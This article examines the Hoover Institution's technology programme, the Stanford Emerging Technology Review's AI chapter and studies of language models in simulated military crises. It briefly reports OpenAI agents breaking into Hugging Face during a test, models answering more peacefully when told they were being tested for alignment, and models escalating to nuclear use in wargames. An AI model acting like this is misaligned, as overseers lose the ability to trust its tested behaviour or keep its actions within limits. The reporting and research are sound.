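# The Hoover Institution's technology policy work and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review

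## The Hoover Institution and the origins of its technology programme

The Hoover Institution is a public-policy research centre at Stanford University in California. Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, directs it. Its fellows work mainly on economics, history, foreign policy and government, and since 2018 it has also run a series of projects on technology. The current one is the Technology Policy Accelerator, which treats artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology, space and other new fields as matters of national security and economic competition. The Accelerator's main product is the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a report on ten technologies for policymakers and business leaders, which Hoover produces with Stanford's School of Engineering.

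### An archive that became a think tank

The Hoover Institution began as a collection of documents. In 1919 Herbert Hoover, a Stanford graduate who had organised food relief in wartime Europe and later became US president, pledged $50,000 to the university to gather records of the First World War. The collection grew into a library that took on research after the Second World War, and the institution has had its present name since 1957, according to its own history.

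The Hoover Institution turned to policy in 1959. Donations were declining, the director had just retired, and some professors and administrators wanted to merge the institution into the university library, according to Stanford Politics' *100 Years of Hoover* (2019). Herbert Hoover opposed the merger and got Stanford's trustees to agree to a resolution that made the organisation "an independent Institution within the frame of Stanford University". In practice, the director answered to the university's president and trustees, not to a dean or the provost, and could propose appointments and budgets without going through any faculty committee. But under the resolution, a Hoover post alone cannot carry academic tenure, and donors must make their gifts to Stanford in Hoover's name.

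Herbert Hoover also wrote a preface to the resolution, in which he said that the institution's purpose must be "to demonstrate the evils of the doctrines of Karl Marx". The mission statement on the institution's website omits that line but keeps his praise of private enterprise and his view that the federal government should act only where local government or the people cannot.

W. Glenn Campbell, the director whom Herbert Hoover chose to carry this out, increased the budget fivefold in a decade. The New York Times later credited him with creating "one of the world's most influential conservative think tanks", a reputation Hoover has kept. The gap between the institution and the rest of the campus narrowed under John Raisian, director from 1989 to 2015, who introduced joint appointments with Stanford departments. By 2021 about two-thirds of senior fellows held tenure in a Stanford department.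 About another fifth fell outside the usual academic categories, many of them from government or the military, according to Stanford Magazine's *A Hoover Handbook* (2021).

Hoover also provides most of its own funding. In the year to August 2025 it spent $130 million and took in $111.4 million, according to the annual report of the Hoover Institution (2025), and it covered the difference largely from reserves and earlier gifts. New gifts brought in $54 million, and the endowment, worth $921 million, paid out $47.4 million. Stanford contributed just under $5 million, a little under 4% of Hoover's spending, towards the library and utilities. Hoover spent $79.5 million on research, but the accounts do not list the Accelerator separately.

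A Board of Overseers with more than a hundred members advises the institution. Stanford's president and the chair of its trustees sit on it because of their positions. The others include the media owner Rupert Murdoch, the conservative donor Rebekah Mercer and people with money in the technology industry, such as the software founder Thomas Siebel and the venture investor Mary Meeker. The technology policy programme therefore belongs to an institution with technology investors on its board, though their membership does not show that overseers steer the research.

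### The dispute over independence and partisanship

Stanford professors have objected to Hoover's independence on and off since 1960. Rice once counted about 14 faculty resolutions and at least six committees on the subject. The most recent objections began with the COVID-19 pandemic. Scott Atlas, a Hoover senior fellow and former head of neuroradiology at Stanford's medical centre, became an adviser to President Trump and made statements about the virus that 98 Stanford physicians and researchers criticised in a public letter. Atlas called the letter defamatory and threatened to sue.

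In September 2020 more than 100 faculty members signed another letter, about Hoover itself, asking whether its mission statement gave it a "predetermined point of view" that did not belong in a research university. Stanford's Faculty Senate voted that November to condemn Atlas's conduct, then set aside two meetings for the larger question about Hoover.

Rice, who had been director for only a few months, spoke at the first discussion, in January 2021. She did not deny that Hoover "has a view". Stanford University's *Stanford's relationship to the Hoover Institution highlights Faculty Senate discussion* (2021) records that she called Hoover's mission statement a set of values that belonged to neither party, and compared them to the commitment to gender equity at Stanford's Clayman Institute. She said those values did not dictate what fellows found. According to figures she showed, Hoover's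 fellows gave money equally to both political parties, while the university as a whole leaned Democratic.

The donation figures rebut the charge that Hoover is an arm of the Republican Party, but they do little to address the faculty letter, which objected to a mission that settles some conclusions in advance. The Clayman comparison is a better reply to the letter because it raises the question of why a stated commitment should disqualify one institute and not another. The critics also complained about accuracy.

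They made it two weeks later. Four professors, from literature, engineering and medicine, presented slides of statements by Hoover fellows on COVID-19, climate change, gender and diversity. David Palumbo-Liu, a professor of comparative literature, granted that many fellows did work of value to Stanford, but said that "too much" of Hoover's output had left "the realm of fact, science and good faith argumentation". The four wanted a committee to study Hoover's relationship with Stanford and report back. Most senators disliked the idea, according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate seeks future report on increased collaboration* (2021). Some thought the committee's task was unclear, and others feared it would threaten academic freedom. Persis Drell, then the provost, said that she received many demands to censure Stanford faculty and that acting on speech from only one side of politics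 would conflict with academic values.

Three-quarters of the senators backed a compromise from John Etchemendy, a former provost, under which Rice and Drell would report by the summer of 2022 on increasing collaboration between Hoover and the rest of the university. The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate votes to put University Provost, Hoover Director in charge* (2021) pointed out the problem that both women had already publicly supported the relationship. David Spiegel, a psychiatrist and one of the four presenters, took the result to mean "Leave us alone. We'll take care of it."

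The Senate later debated whether Hoover should drop Murdoch and Mercer as overseers, and both were still on the board in 2025. In November 2024 the Senate declined to rescind the Atlas censure. In October 2025 it decided that it has no power to condemn or rebuke individuals, according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes against power to condemn or rebuke* (2025). Etchemendy had taken a similar position when he opposed the original censure. The decision did not settle how much say the faculty should have over Hoover.

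### Technology work before the Accelerator

Meanwhile, Hoover was building up its work on technology. George Shultz, an economist and former secretary of state who was then a senior fellow, started the first sustained effort in 2018, a project on "governance in an emerging new world" that he co-led with James Timbie. It held a panel roughly every three weeks during the academic year, most of them on a country or region, with papers for each. The project covered AI as one force among several, alongside ageing populations, migration and 3D printing. According to the Hoover Institution's (2018) announcement, Shultz expected AI to change the workplace and strengthen the armed forces of states and the capabilities of non-state groups, faster than governments usually respond. The project closed in August 2020, and Shultz and Timbie (2020) brought its findings together in a book that November. Shultz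 died early the next year.

Within months, in spring 2021, Hoover launched a successor, the Technology, Economics, and Governance Working Group, chaired by John Taylor, an economist and former Treasury official, and Amy Zegart, a political scientist. The group dropped its predecessor's coverage of demography and world regions and studied technological competition with China, cybersecurity, privacy, disinformation on social media and the market power of large technology firms.

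The chairs had a position on regulation from the start. In the Hoover Institution's launch announcement, which promised "objective analysis", Taylor and Zegart warned that heavy-handed regulation could impede American innovation and called for market-based policies. A critic could fairly take this as an example of what the faculty letter had complained about. In the group's defence, its statement of aims presented the case against breaking up technology firms mostly as a list of questions that advocates of break-ups had yet to answer. The general leaning has not changed. At a Hoover event in September 2024, Rice put herself "in the 'run hard and fast' category" on AI and favoured light regulation "while we understand what's happening here".

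The working group's more lasting contribution may have been the meetings it hosted. On 6 May 2022 Hoover brought technology executives, venture capitalists and foreign-policy experts together for roundtables with Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. Russia had invaded Ukraine ten weeks earlier, and much of the discussion was about how private companies and commercial technology can affect a war. Each session ended with ideas for regulation or self-governance, but the short account by the Hoover Institution (2022) does not list them. The sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. According to the account, the working group committed to acting as a go-between for Silicon Valley and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.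 Neuberger left government in 2025 and is now a visiting fellow at Hoover.

### How the Accelerator came about

Rice tells the origin story differently. In her account, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, visited Hoover and spent a session listening to Stanford scientists describe their fields. At the end he asked how he was supposed to keep up, and Zegart then saw that Hoover could specialise in bringing scientists and policymakers together. Rice told this story at the Accelerator's launch party, and the Hoover Institution's transcript dates the visit only to "several years ago". She did not mention the Faculty Senate's request for more collaboration, although a joint venture with the School of Engineering closely matches that request.

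Did the Accelerator grow out of the working group? Hoover does not seem to have announced a handover, but the evidence for one is good:

- The working group was still holding events under its own name in October 2023. The Accelerator's first newsletter, from early 2025, mentions an interview that the Accelerator had conducted the previous October, so the new name was probably in use by autumn 2024. The official launch came later, on 16 June 2025.
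- Zegart led both. Taylor does not appear among the Accelerator's leaders, though his Hoover biography still describes him as co-chair of the working group.
- On the Hoover Institution's website, the working group's old address now opens the Accelerator's page.
- The idea for the Review came out of the working group and earlier symposiums, according to The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution announces creation of The Stanford Emerging Technology Review*, and the Review is now part of the Accelerator.

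The Accelerator looks like the working group under a new name and with a changed agenda. The economist's half of that agenda has shrunk, and no current initiative deals with antitrust or social media. Biology, space and defence procurement have replaced those subjects.

Zegart's field is intelligence. She took her doctorate in political science at Stanford, worked as a McKinsey consultant and on the National Security Council staff, and taught public policy at the University of California, Los Angeles. Her book *Spying Blind* (2007) is a study of why the CIA and FBI failed to adapt before the attacks of 11 September 2001. She then wrote a book on political risk with Rice, followed by *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms* (2022), which covers the history and future of American intelligence. That background helps explain why the Accelerator spends so much effort on how governments are caught by surprise.

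Rice has had a similar career at a higher level. She was national security adviser to President George W. Bush from 2001 to 2005 and secretary of state from 2005 to 2009. She has also been Stanford's provost, which is useful experience because she needs the cooperation of departments she doesn't run.

### What the Accelerator runs now

In November 2026 the Accelerator's page listed six initiatives.

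- The Stanford Emerging Technology Review has published editions in 2023, 2025 and 2026.
- Accelerating Defense Tech Innovation tries to connect start-ups with the Pentagon. Dan Berkenstock has written papers for it, including *The Defense Tech Playbook*, and argues that the military should align its purchasing with private investment and reward officers who champion new technology, as PolicyEd (2025), Hoover's educational site, summarises.
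- Bio-Strategies and Leadership, under the bioengineer Drew Endy, makes the case for biology as a strategic domain. It has produced *Biosecurity Really*, a report with nine groups of recommendations, as well as training camps for congressional staff and a summit in April 2026 that drew more than 350 people.
- Leadership for Responsible Space Policy, under the aerospace engineer Simone D'Amico, has published a two-part report on crowding in orbit. The second part calls on the United States to set up civil traffic coordination for satellites, invest in AI and better sensors to manage it, and promote its standards abroad, according to the Hoover Institution.
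- Tech Track II is a series of dialogues on national security between US officials, technology executives and academics.
- Nerds of the Roundtable appears to be the podcast that Zegart promised at the launch, where she asked guests to write possible titles on whiteboards.

An older version of the page also listed a robotics initiative, marked "coming soon", and the Tech Futures Lab, which runs exercises on technological surprise with a $2.5 million grant from the Hewlett Foundation. Neither is on the list now. The robotics initiative had not launched when it was removed. The lab has probably not closed, because a research assistant was still working with it in October 2026.

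The School of Engineering, the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies and the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), a partner in the Review, are parts of Stanford separate from Hoover. Their staff and Hoover's overlap a good deal. Zegart is a senior fellow at Hoover, HAI and Freeman Spogli, and an associate director of HAI. Endy and D'Amico are Stanford professors who also hold Hoover's science fellowship, created for scientists who study the policy side of their fields. Fei-Fei Li, who works with Rice and Zegart on the Review, belongs to HAI.

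Zegart sits on the board of Kratos, a defence contractor. Mike Kuiken, a Hoover visiting fellow who helps with the biosecurity training, is on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, according to the biographies on the Hoover Institution's *Technology, AI & Innovation* page.

At the launch, Rice said of Hoover, "We are, for the most part, not scientists ...". Late in 2025, more than two years after the Review's first edition, Hoover was still planning to recruit its first fellow dedicated to studying AI.

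## The Stanford Emerging Technology Review, 2023 to 2026

The scientists Hoover borrows do much of their Hoover work on the Review's ten technology chapters. In the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Foreword* (2023), the co-chairs give an account of how the Review began that resembles Rice's story about Senator Warner, but they describe visits by several senior officials in 2022. The co-chairs also found that many of the university's leading scientists did not know one another. Rice gathered professors for a series of lunches and then a dinner at her house, according to Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more* (2023).

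### How an edition is made

Rice and Zegart chair the Review with Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering. Taylor was a fourth co-chair for the first two editions. Herbert Lin, a specialist in cybersecurity policy, directs the project and is editor in chief.

Tenured professors lead the work on each field and present it at seminars for other contributors, discussants and the Review's advisory board. Postdoctoral researchers and undergraduates interview other faculty members and draft background material. For the first edition, 18 postdocs and 11 undergraduates spent a year on this work and held 75 interviews across 30 departments. The 2026 AI chapter credits Fei-Fei Li, the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student.

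Each chapter therefore gets a good deal of expert scrutiny, nearly all of it from people close to Stanford. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Foreword* (2026) does not mention outside peer review. The co-chairs describe the report as "a view from Stanford, not the view from Stanford" and accept that contributors may disagree with parts of it.

Each chapter in the 2026 edition has four parts:

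- an overview of the field's main concepts and terms
- recent developments
- an "over the horizon" look at where the technology is going
- the policy issues that matter most over the next few years

Earlier editions had three parts and covered policy in the third. The first ten chapters are followed by one that covers themes common to several fields and another that applies every field to economic growth, national security, sustainability, health and civil society.

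### What changed between editions

The Review describes itself as annual, but there was no 2024 edition. According to its website, the team postponed production until a new administration was in office at the start of 2025. The delay made sense for a report aimed at officials, but it left the AI chapter without an update for more than a year. The third edition launched in January 2026, according to the Hoover Institution.

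| Edition | The list of ten | Named problems with AI | Third "key takeaway" on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI, biotechnology, cryptography, materials, neuroscience, nuclear, robotics, semiconductors, space, sustainable energy | 9 | Experts disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk |
| 2025 | Lasers enter; nuclear and sustainable energy merge | 10 | Mandatory rules will meet stiff opposition; voluntary ones are likelier to win support |
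| 2026 | Quantum technologies enter; lasers leave | 7 | Nations are competing to shape global AI rules and standards |

The editors choose fields that already appear on lists from government, business and think tanks, and they consult scientists at Stanford and elsewhere, according to a Stanford Emerging Technology Review web page (2026). Popular interest also influences their choices. In the foreword to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2025* (2025), the co-chairs said they covered quantum computing in the semiconductor chapter to stress that quantum breakthroughs would leave many computing needs unmet. A year later they gave quantum technologies their own chapter, citing "so much current interest". They moved lasers, which they now regard as more of an enabling technology, to the chapter on common themes.

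The AI chapter changed more than the list did. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had a section on existential concerns, which cited the May 2023 statement by senior researchers that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The section also included the counterargument that talk of doomsday distracts from harms AI already causes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) kept the section but no longer cited the statement. It added that nobody had offered substantial evidence that current models showed the beginnings of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

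The 2026 chapter no longer has the section, so an official who read only that chapter would not learn of the debate over existential risk. It's hard to tell whether the editors changed their minds or wanted the space, because the web page that introduces the 2026 fields still mentions the debate.

### The 2026 AI chapter

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is mostly about foundation models, large systems that learn from vast and varied data and can handle many kinds of tasks, whereas older machine-learning systems each solved one problem. A foundation model can apply what it has learned in one context to another, and developers can adapt it with a little extra training.

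The model stores what it learns in billions or trillions of parameters, which the chapter compares to adjustable knobs. Training sets their values. A large language model, the best-known type, uses them to predict which words are likely to come next. "Thank you" is far more common than "thank zebras", so a model drafting a thank-you note is much more likely to follow "thank" with "you".

This is a fair first explanation, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers rely on that method for the "reasoning models" that the chapter mentions only briefly. A reader who knows only about word prediction will struggle to see why AI agents have improved so fast.

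The chapter illustrates the scale with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Training it took an estimated 50 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 4,500 American households use in a year at an average of about 11,000 kilowatt-hours each.

The estimate is plausible. By the chapter's figures, about 25,000 chips ran for 100 days, or 60 million chip-hours, so the estimate works out to 0.83 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia rates that chip at up to 0.4 kilowatts, and servers and cooling could account for the rest. But the endnote cites a blog post from December 2022, before GPT-4 came out. The 2023 edition cited a later post by the same blogger that was about GPT-4.

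Answering questions also uses a lot of energy. A ChatGPT query uses about 2 watt-hours, according to the chapter. At 200 million queries a day, which is within the chapter's "hundreds of millions", ChatGPT would take about four months to use as much electricity as training GPT-4 did. These numbers are useful as order-of-magnitude estimates, but they describe a model that was nearly three years old when the edition appeared.

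The chapter then lists seven limitations and risks:

- **Explainability.** AI systems generally cannot explain their reasoning or where their information came from, which matters most in fields such as medicine.
- **Bias and fairness.** Models reproduce the biases in their training data. A facial recognition system that learned mainly from one ethnic group may do badly on others.
- **Vulnerability to attacks.** Changes to a few pixels, invisible to the eye, can make a system read a stop sign as a yield sign. Agents give attackers more ways in.
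- **Deepfakes.** Fake audio and video did less damage in the 2024 US elections than many people feared, and crude edits were more common than AI fakes. The chapter still expects the risk to grow.
- **Privacy.** Training data can include personal information, which a model may later disclose.
- **Overtrust.** In one experiment, developers with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure.
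- **Hallucinations.** A Stanford professor asked a model for ten of her publications and got five real ones and five inventions. When she pointed out the errors, it made up two more.

The coding experiment, described as "recent" in the 2026 chapter, dates from 2022 and had already appeared in the 2023 edition.

The chapter lists separate faults for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multistep tasks with little human input. Their memory is limited because they can handle only so much text at once, and the chapter describes this limit as too low for many long tasks, especially those that run over several sessions. Agents are also unreliable. They drift from their goals, repeat the same steps in endless loops, or use up their computing resources. They also have trouble working with other software, but the chapter reports progress on this problem. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft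 have all adopted the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

The chapter's seven risks do not include loss of human control. The closest is goal drift, which the chapter treats purely as a reliability fault, where the agent loses track of its objective and turns to less relevant ones. That definition doesn't cover an agent that competently pursues an objective by means its operators would forbid, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

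The 2026 chapter also drops the 2025 chapter's statement that the United States, Britain and France had committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The 2026 edition addresses the subject only in other parts. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Technology Applications by Policy Area* (2026) remarks that adversaries may not share the Pentagon's ethical concerns about AI in nuclear command. In the foreword, the co-chairs give AI-enabled nuclear disasters as a reason for scientific cooperation with China.

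#### China, regulation and talent

The chapter contrasts American companies, which push for the most capable models, with China, which spreads existing AI through its schools, factories and government and releases models that anyone can download. These releases and cheaper training methods may weaken export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips abroad. According to the chapter, policymakers can restrain rivals, speed up American innovation and adoption, or try both. The edition's semiconductor takeaways are firmer: export controls constrain China in the short term but will probably push it to build technology less exposed to Western pressure.

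The chapter describes state AI laws as a growing patchwork. Colorado requires developers and users of "high-risk" systems to prevent discrimination, Texas bans AI for behavioural manipulation, and California makes developers disclose training data. Supporters say the states can test different policies, while critics say the laws burden interstate commerce. The chapter does not name California's SB 53, the most important state law missing from its table for readers interested in catastrophic risk. Since January 2026, that law has required developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety frameworks.

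The chapter's strongest warning is that the United States "is eating its seed corn" because AI researchers are leaving universities for companies. In 2022, about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry, 20% into academia and under 1% into government. Researchers leave partly for higher pay and more computing power. In 2024, Princeton planned to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips, while Meta planned to buy 350,000. The chapter also cites cuts in federal research funding and changes in immigration policy as causes.

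The federal government's main response is the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that shares computing power and data with academics. The CREATE AI Act of 2025 puts its funding at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Technology companies invested more than $27 billion in AI in 2023, over 60 times that annual amount.

### How well the chapter has aged

Much of the chapter dates from September 2025, and its statement that agents "face major limitations" was right at the time. The next month, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

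METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found similar progress that month. It measures task length by how long a skilled person would take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, most of them in software. The chapter's doubts about memory and long tasks are badly out of date. In March 2026, The AI Breakdown's podcast episode on the chapter, *Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), was subtitled "AI Agents Aren't Ready for Work Yet". That was a reasonable reading of the chapter, but a poor guide for an employer by the end of the year.

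The chapter's warning about reliability has held up better. An agent that matches a professional on 41% of projects falls short on the other 59%, and METR's measure allows a model to fail half the time. It was also right that researchers lack good ways to measure what models can do. METR reported in the same study that AI research skills are getting harder to measure as they improve.

Explainability also remains a problem. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, shifted from trying to explain them fully to building safety tools that could produce results within 18 months. On deepfakes, Nieman Lab reported a count of $187 million spent promoting AI-generated political ads in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Many of the ads were not deceptive, so the count shows that campaigns use the technology far more, but not that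 it changed any result.

John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who advises the project, cautioned in 2023 that an annual report would not be enough for policymakers to keep up, as Axios reported, and the team planned podcasts, further reports and events to fill the gaps. The parts of the AI chapter on basic concepts, data and talent can last a year or more, but its judgements about what AI cannot do need a date beside them because they can become outdated sooner.

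### Frontier bias and other common themes

The executive summary of *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* lists fifteen themes that cut across the ten fields. The most distinctive is "frontier bias", the mistaken assumption that only the newest technologies in a field can transform society. People with this bias overlook important uses of older technologies.

The co-chairs' example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language model showed that it is possible to succeed without the most advanced computing resources. The example isn't ideal, because DeepSeek's model was itself close to the frontier. The summary includes a better one, though it is used there to make a different point. Gutenberg had his printing press in 1452, but successful newspapers didn't appear for another 150 years or more, when Dutch publishers made them profitable by using less paper.

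Another theme is that countries can rarely keep a technology to themselves for long, even one their own scientists invented. This supports the AI chapter's doubts about export controls, though delaying other countries by a few years may still be worthwhile.

A third is the "valley of death", the gap between showing that an idea works and turning it into a product that sells. Research grants have usually run out by then, and private investors may still find the risk too high. The summary adds that "new funding models are needed to bridge this gap", which sounds like a recommendation.

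### The rule against recommendations

The Review officially offers "no specific policy recommendations", as all three forewords state. The co-chairs explain that Washington already has plenty of reports whose advice went out of date or was forgotten. Contributors may advocate what they like elsewhere, but the joint report's mission is "informing, not advocating".

Yet the forewords make a sustained case for one policy: more federal money for basic research, meaning research into fundamental questions with no foreseeable commercial use. The 2026 edition argues that basic research takes decades and often fails, so companies that need a return will not pay for enough of it. It says that only the federal government can make such large, risky investments, and that universities and national laboratories do the work. It credits basic research with the internet, GPS and MRI scanners, and notes that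 Google grew out of a National Science Foundation grant to Stanford professors. It also warns that federal research and development spending fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.66% in 2016, while China's spending on basic research is growing six times as fast as America's and could overtake it by the end of the decade.

The first half of this argument is strong. Economists have long held that markets underfund knowledge that anyone can use. The figures are weaker:

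- The 1964 figure comes from the height of the space race and covers all federal research and development, most of which then went to defence and space and not to basic science at universities.
- A falling share of GDP is not a falling budget. The American economy more than quadrupled in real terms between 1964 and 2016, so actual spending rose.
- The series ends in 2016, and all three editions use the same two numbers.
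- The forecast about China extends the trend from 2012 to 2024 in a straight line. It also leaves out the Trump administration's proposed cuts for 2026, which would bring the crossover closer.

None of this refutes the case for basic research, but a report intended to inform readers should have included the first two points.

Stanford would also gain from the policy, since it is a large research university and Widom's school competes for federal grants. The co-chairs praise Stanford's record at length and admit that universities must regain public trust, but they do not mention that their own university would benefit. Hoover would gain less because its money comes mainly from gifts and its endowment.

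The editors' best defence rests on the word "specific", since the Review names no sum and endorses no bill. A report on the state of science could also hardly leave out who pays for it. Self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and people at universities are well placed to see what happens when funding runs out. That defence works for the AI chapter, which mostly sets out options, but less well for the forewords or for a takeaway in the biotechnology chapter that calls for "swift and ambitious actions" to avoid falling behind China.

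The AI Breakdown's host took the rule at face value and described the report as deliberately trying to inform rather than advocate. Axios was more sceptical. It noted in 2023 that, despite the rule, Hoover had "a clear view" that the United States and its allies should lead in technology, and that Rice used the press day to caution against regulating too early. The view about American leadership also appears in the Review, as the first of the three observations that the co-chairs say guide their work.

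## Research and argument on AI and national security, 2024 to 2026

Outside the Review, Hoover scholars argue freely for policies, and some also run experiments and collect data. In one of their first large studies of AI and security, they tested whether a language model would make the same choices in a military crisis as experienced national security experts.

### Language models in a simulated crisis

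Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, tested this with a wargame, an exercise in which players make decisions in a fictional conflict. Two of the six authors, Jacquelyn Schneider and Jacob Ganz, belonged to the Hoover Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative, which is not one of the Accelerator's projects.

The game takes place in 2026. A US aircraft carrier group faces a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and the players advise the president. They know the president's priorities: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. In the first of two moves, they also set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players must respond to a China that wants either to escalate or to keep things as they are. The players can choose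 from 21 actions across the two moves.

The 214 human players had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, and played in 48 teams. The researchers also told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate teams of six discussing the problem, and ran 80 games with each set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on nine. But this count treats all actions as equally important. GPT-3.5 was also the model most likely to fire on Chinese vessels, and it fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. All three models were more likely than the humans to choose to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not more aggressive in every respect.

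In the simulated discussions, players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Telling the model that every player was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did.

The study's weakest step is having one model write the lines for all six players, because imitating a committee is a different task from giving advice. When the researchers asked for a team's decision without any dialogue, the models chose less aggressive actions, so part of the result comes from the set-up. Even so, the study supports its modest advice that officials should be cautious about using models as direct substitutes for human recommendations.

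Schneider has since made the point more strongly, telling Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," according to The Decoder. LeMay was a Cold War general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. She and her team suspect this aggression comes from the training data, because writing about war dwells on escalation.

#### What newer models do

All three models are now long out of date, and the evidence on their successors is mixed. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) report that tactical nuclear strikes occurred in 95% of the games. They share Schneider's suspicion about training data and warn that games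 between AI models provide little evidence of how people would behave.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports a different result. In the nuclear crisis it describes, the models kept finding ways out until one side was given the explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms. Then they used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could make any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a list. But the result raises the possibility that earlier studies measured the effects of the game's rules more than the models' own tendencies.

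The largest of these studies comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 9,514 prompts to eight models, five times each. In crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. The models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of these prompts.

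Jensen and colleagues had no human players for comparison, so they could not determine whether experts would have made fewer threats. The 2024 study is still worth reading because it compared models with human players, and someone should repeat that comparison with current models.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence, which told the model it was being tested for alignment with human values, cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and the ratings fell for every model. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 with it. A model that recognises a wargame as a safety test may therefore look more peaceful than it would be as an adviser.

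### A defensive agenda for AI

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) is about what enemies might do with AI, whereas the wargames are about a government's own use of it. Philip Zelikow, a Hoover senior fellow and former diplomat, wrote the essay with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation. It is a policy argument and contains no new data.

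The paper argues that "AI safety" had come to mean checking the products of private companies. It supports continuing those checks, but they show only what the companies' own models can do. A hostile state might use methods or data that no Western company has, and a government that had tested only commercial products would not anticipate the result. The paper also calls for governments to assess a second danger, losing control of a highly capable model that does not share its makers' aims.

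Their agenda starts with assessing these threats and developing countermeasures. They compare the work on countermeasures to vaccine research, in which scientists handle dangerous pathogens in high-security laboratories. Defenders may likewise have to work with dangerous AI, sometimes by combining a commercial model with classified data. Governments would also prepare society for attacks, especially cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and plan for unexpected developments in the technology.

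Companies have most of the expertise, so the authors propose a "historic public-private partnership". Companies need chips, electricity, building permits, training data and protection for their data centres. In return for its help, the government could demand security standards and perhaps limit how far a company expands into related businesses. Because "companies should not grade their own homework", governments would still need their own capacity to evaluate models.

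The paper describes three circles of international cooperation. The smallest is a group of close allies that share the defence work. Around it is a larger group of countries and companies that produce AI or supply what it needs, and the widest circle includes everyone else who is worried about the risks.

They also want independent evaluation of powerful open-weights models, which users can download and alter, before release, because bad actors will strip out the safeguards. By contrast, in a Hoover Institution conversation about DeepSeek, Zegart and Elizabeth Economy, a Hoover specialist on China, raised the argument that the United States should be more open with its AI research.

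The plan depends on a capable central government body, and this part of it has fared worst. That body was to be the US AI Safety Institute, then about a year old. It has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a budget of $10 million, which is less than a top laboratory pays one senior researcher, according to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. The vaccine comparison is also awkward, because a rival that learns of a secret programme to build dangerous AI for defence cannot easily tell that it is defensive.

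Schmidt and Cuéllar also had possible conflicts of interest. Schmidt made his career at Google, and according to the biographies that Zelikow and colleagues published with the essay, Cuéllar was on the board of Inflection AI. Both knew the industry well, but it would also gain from much of what they proposed.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

In December 2024, Zelikow and colleagues called Americans "too complacent" about their lead in AI and named DeepSeek's R1 among the impressive Chinese models. DeepSeek's full release of R1 the following month caused American technology shares to fall sharply. Zegart wanted to know who had built the model. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five research papers. Emerson Johnston was then a master's student at Stanford,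 and HAI collaborated on the study.

They used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, to find where each author had studied or worked. In June 2026 they added two more papers, and the Hoover Institution published the update.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
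| Any US affiliation | 49 (24.4%) | 80 (29.5%) |

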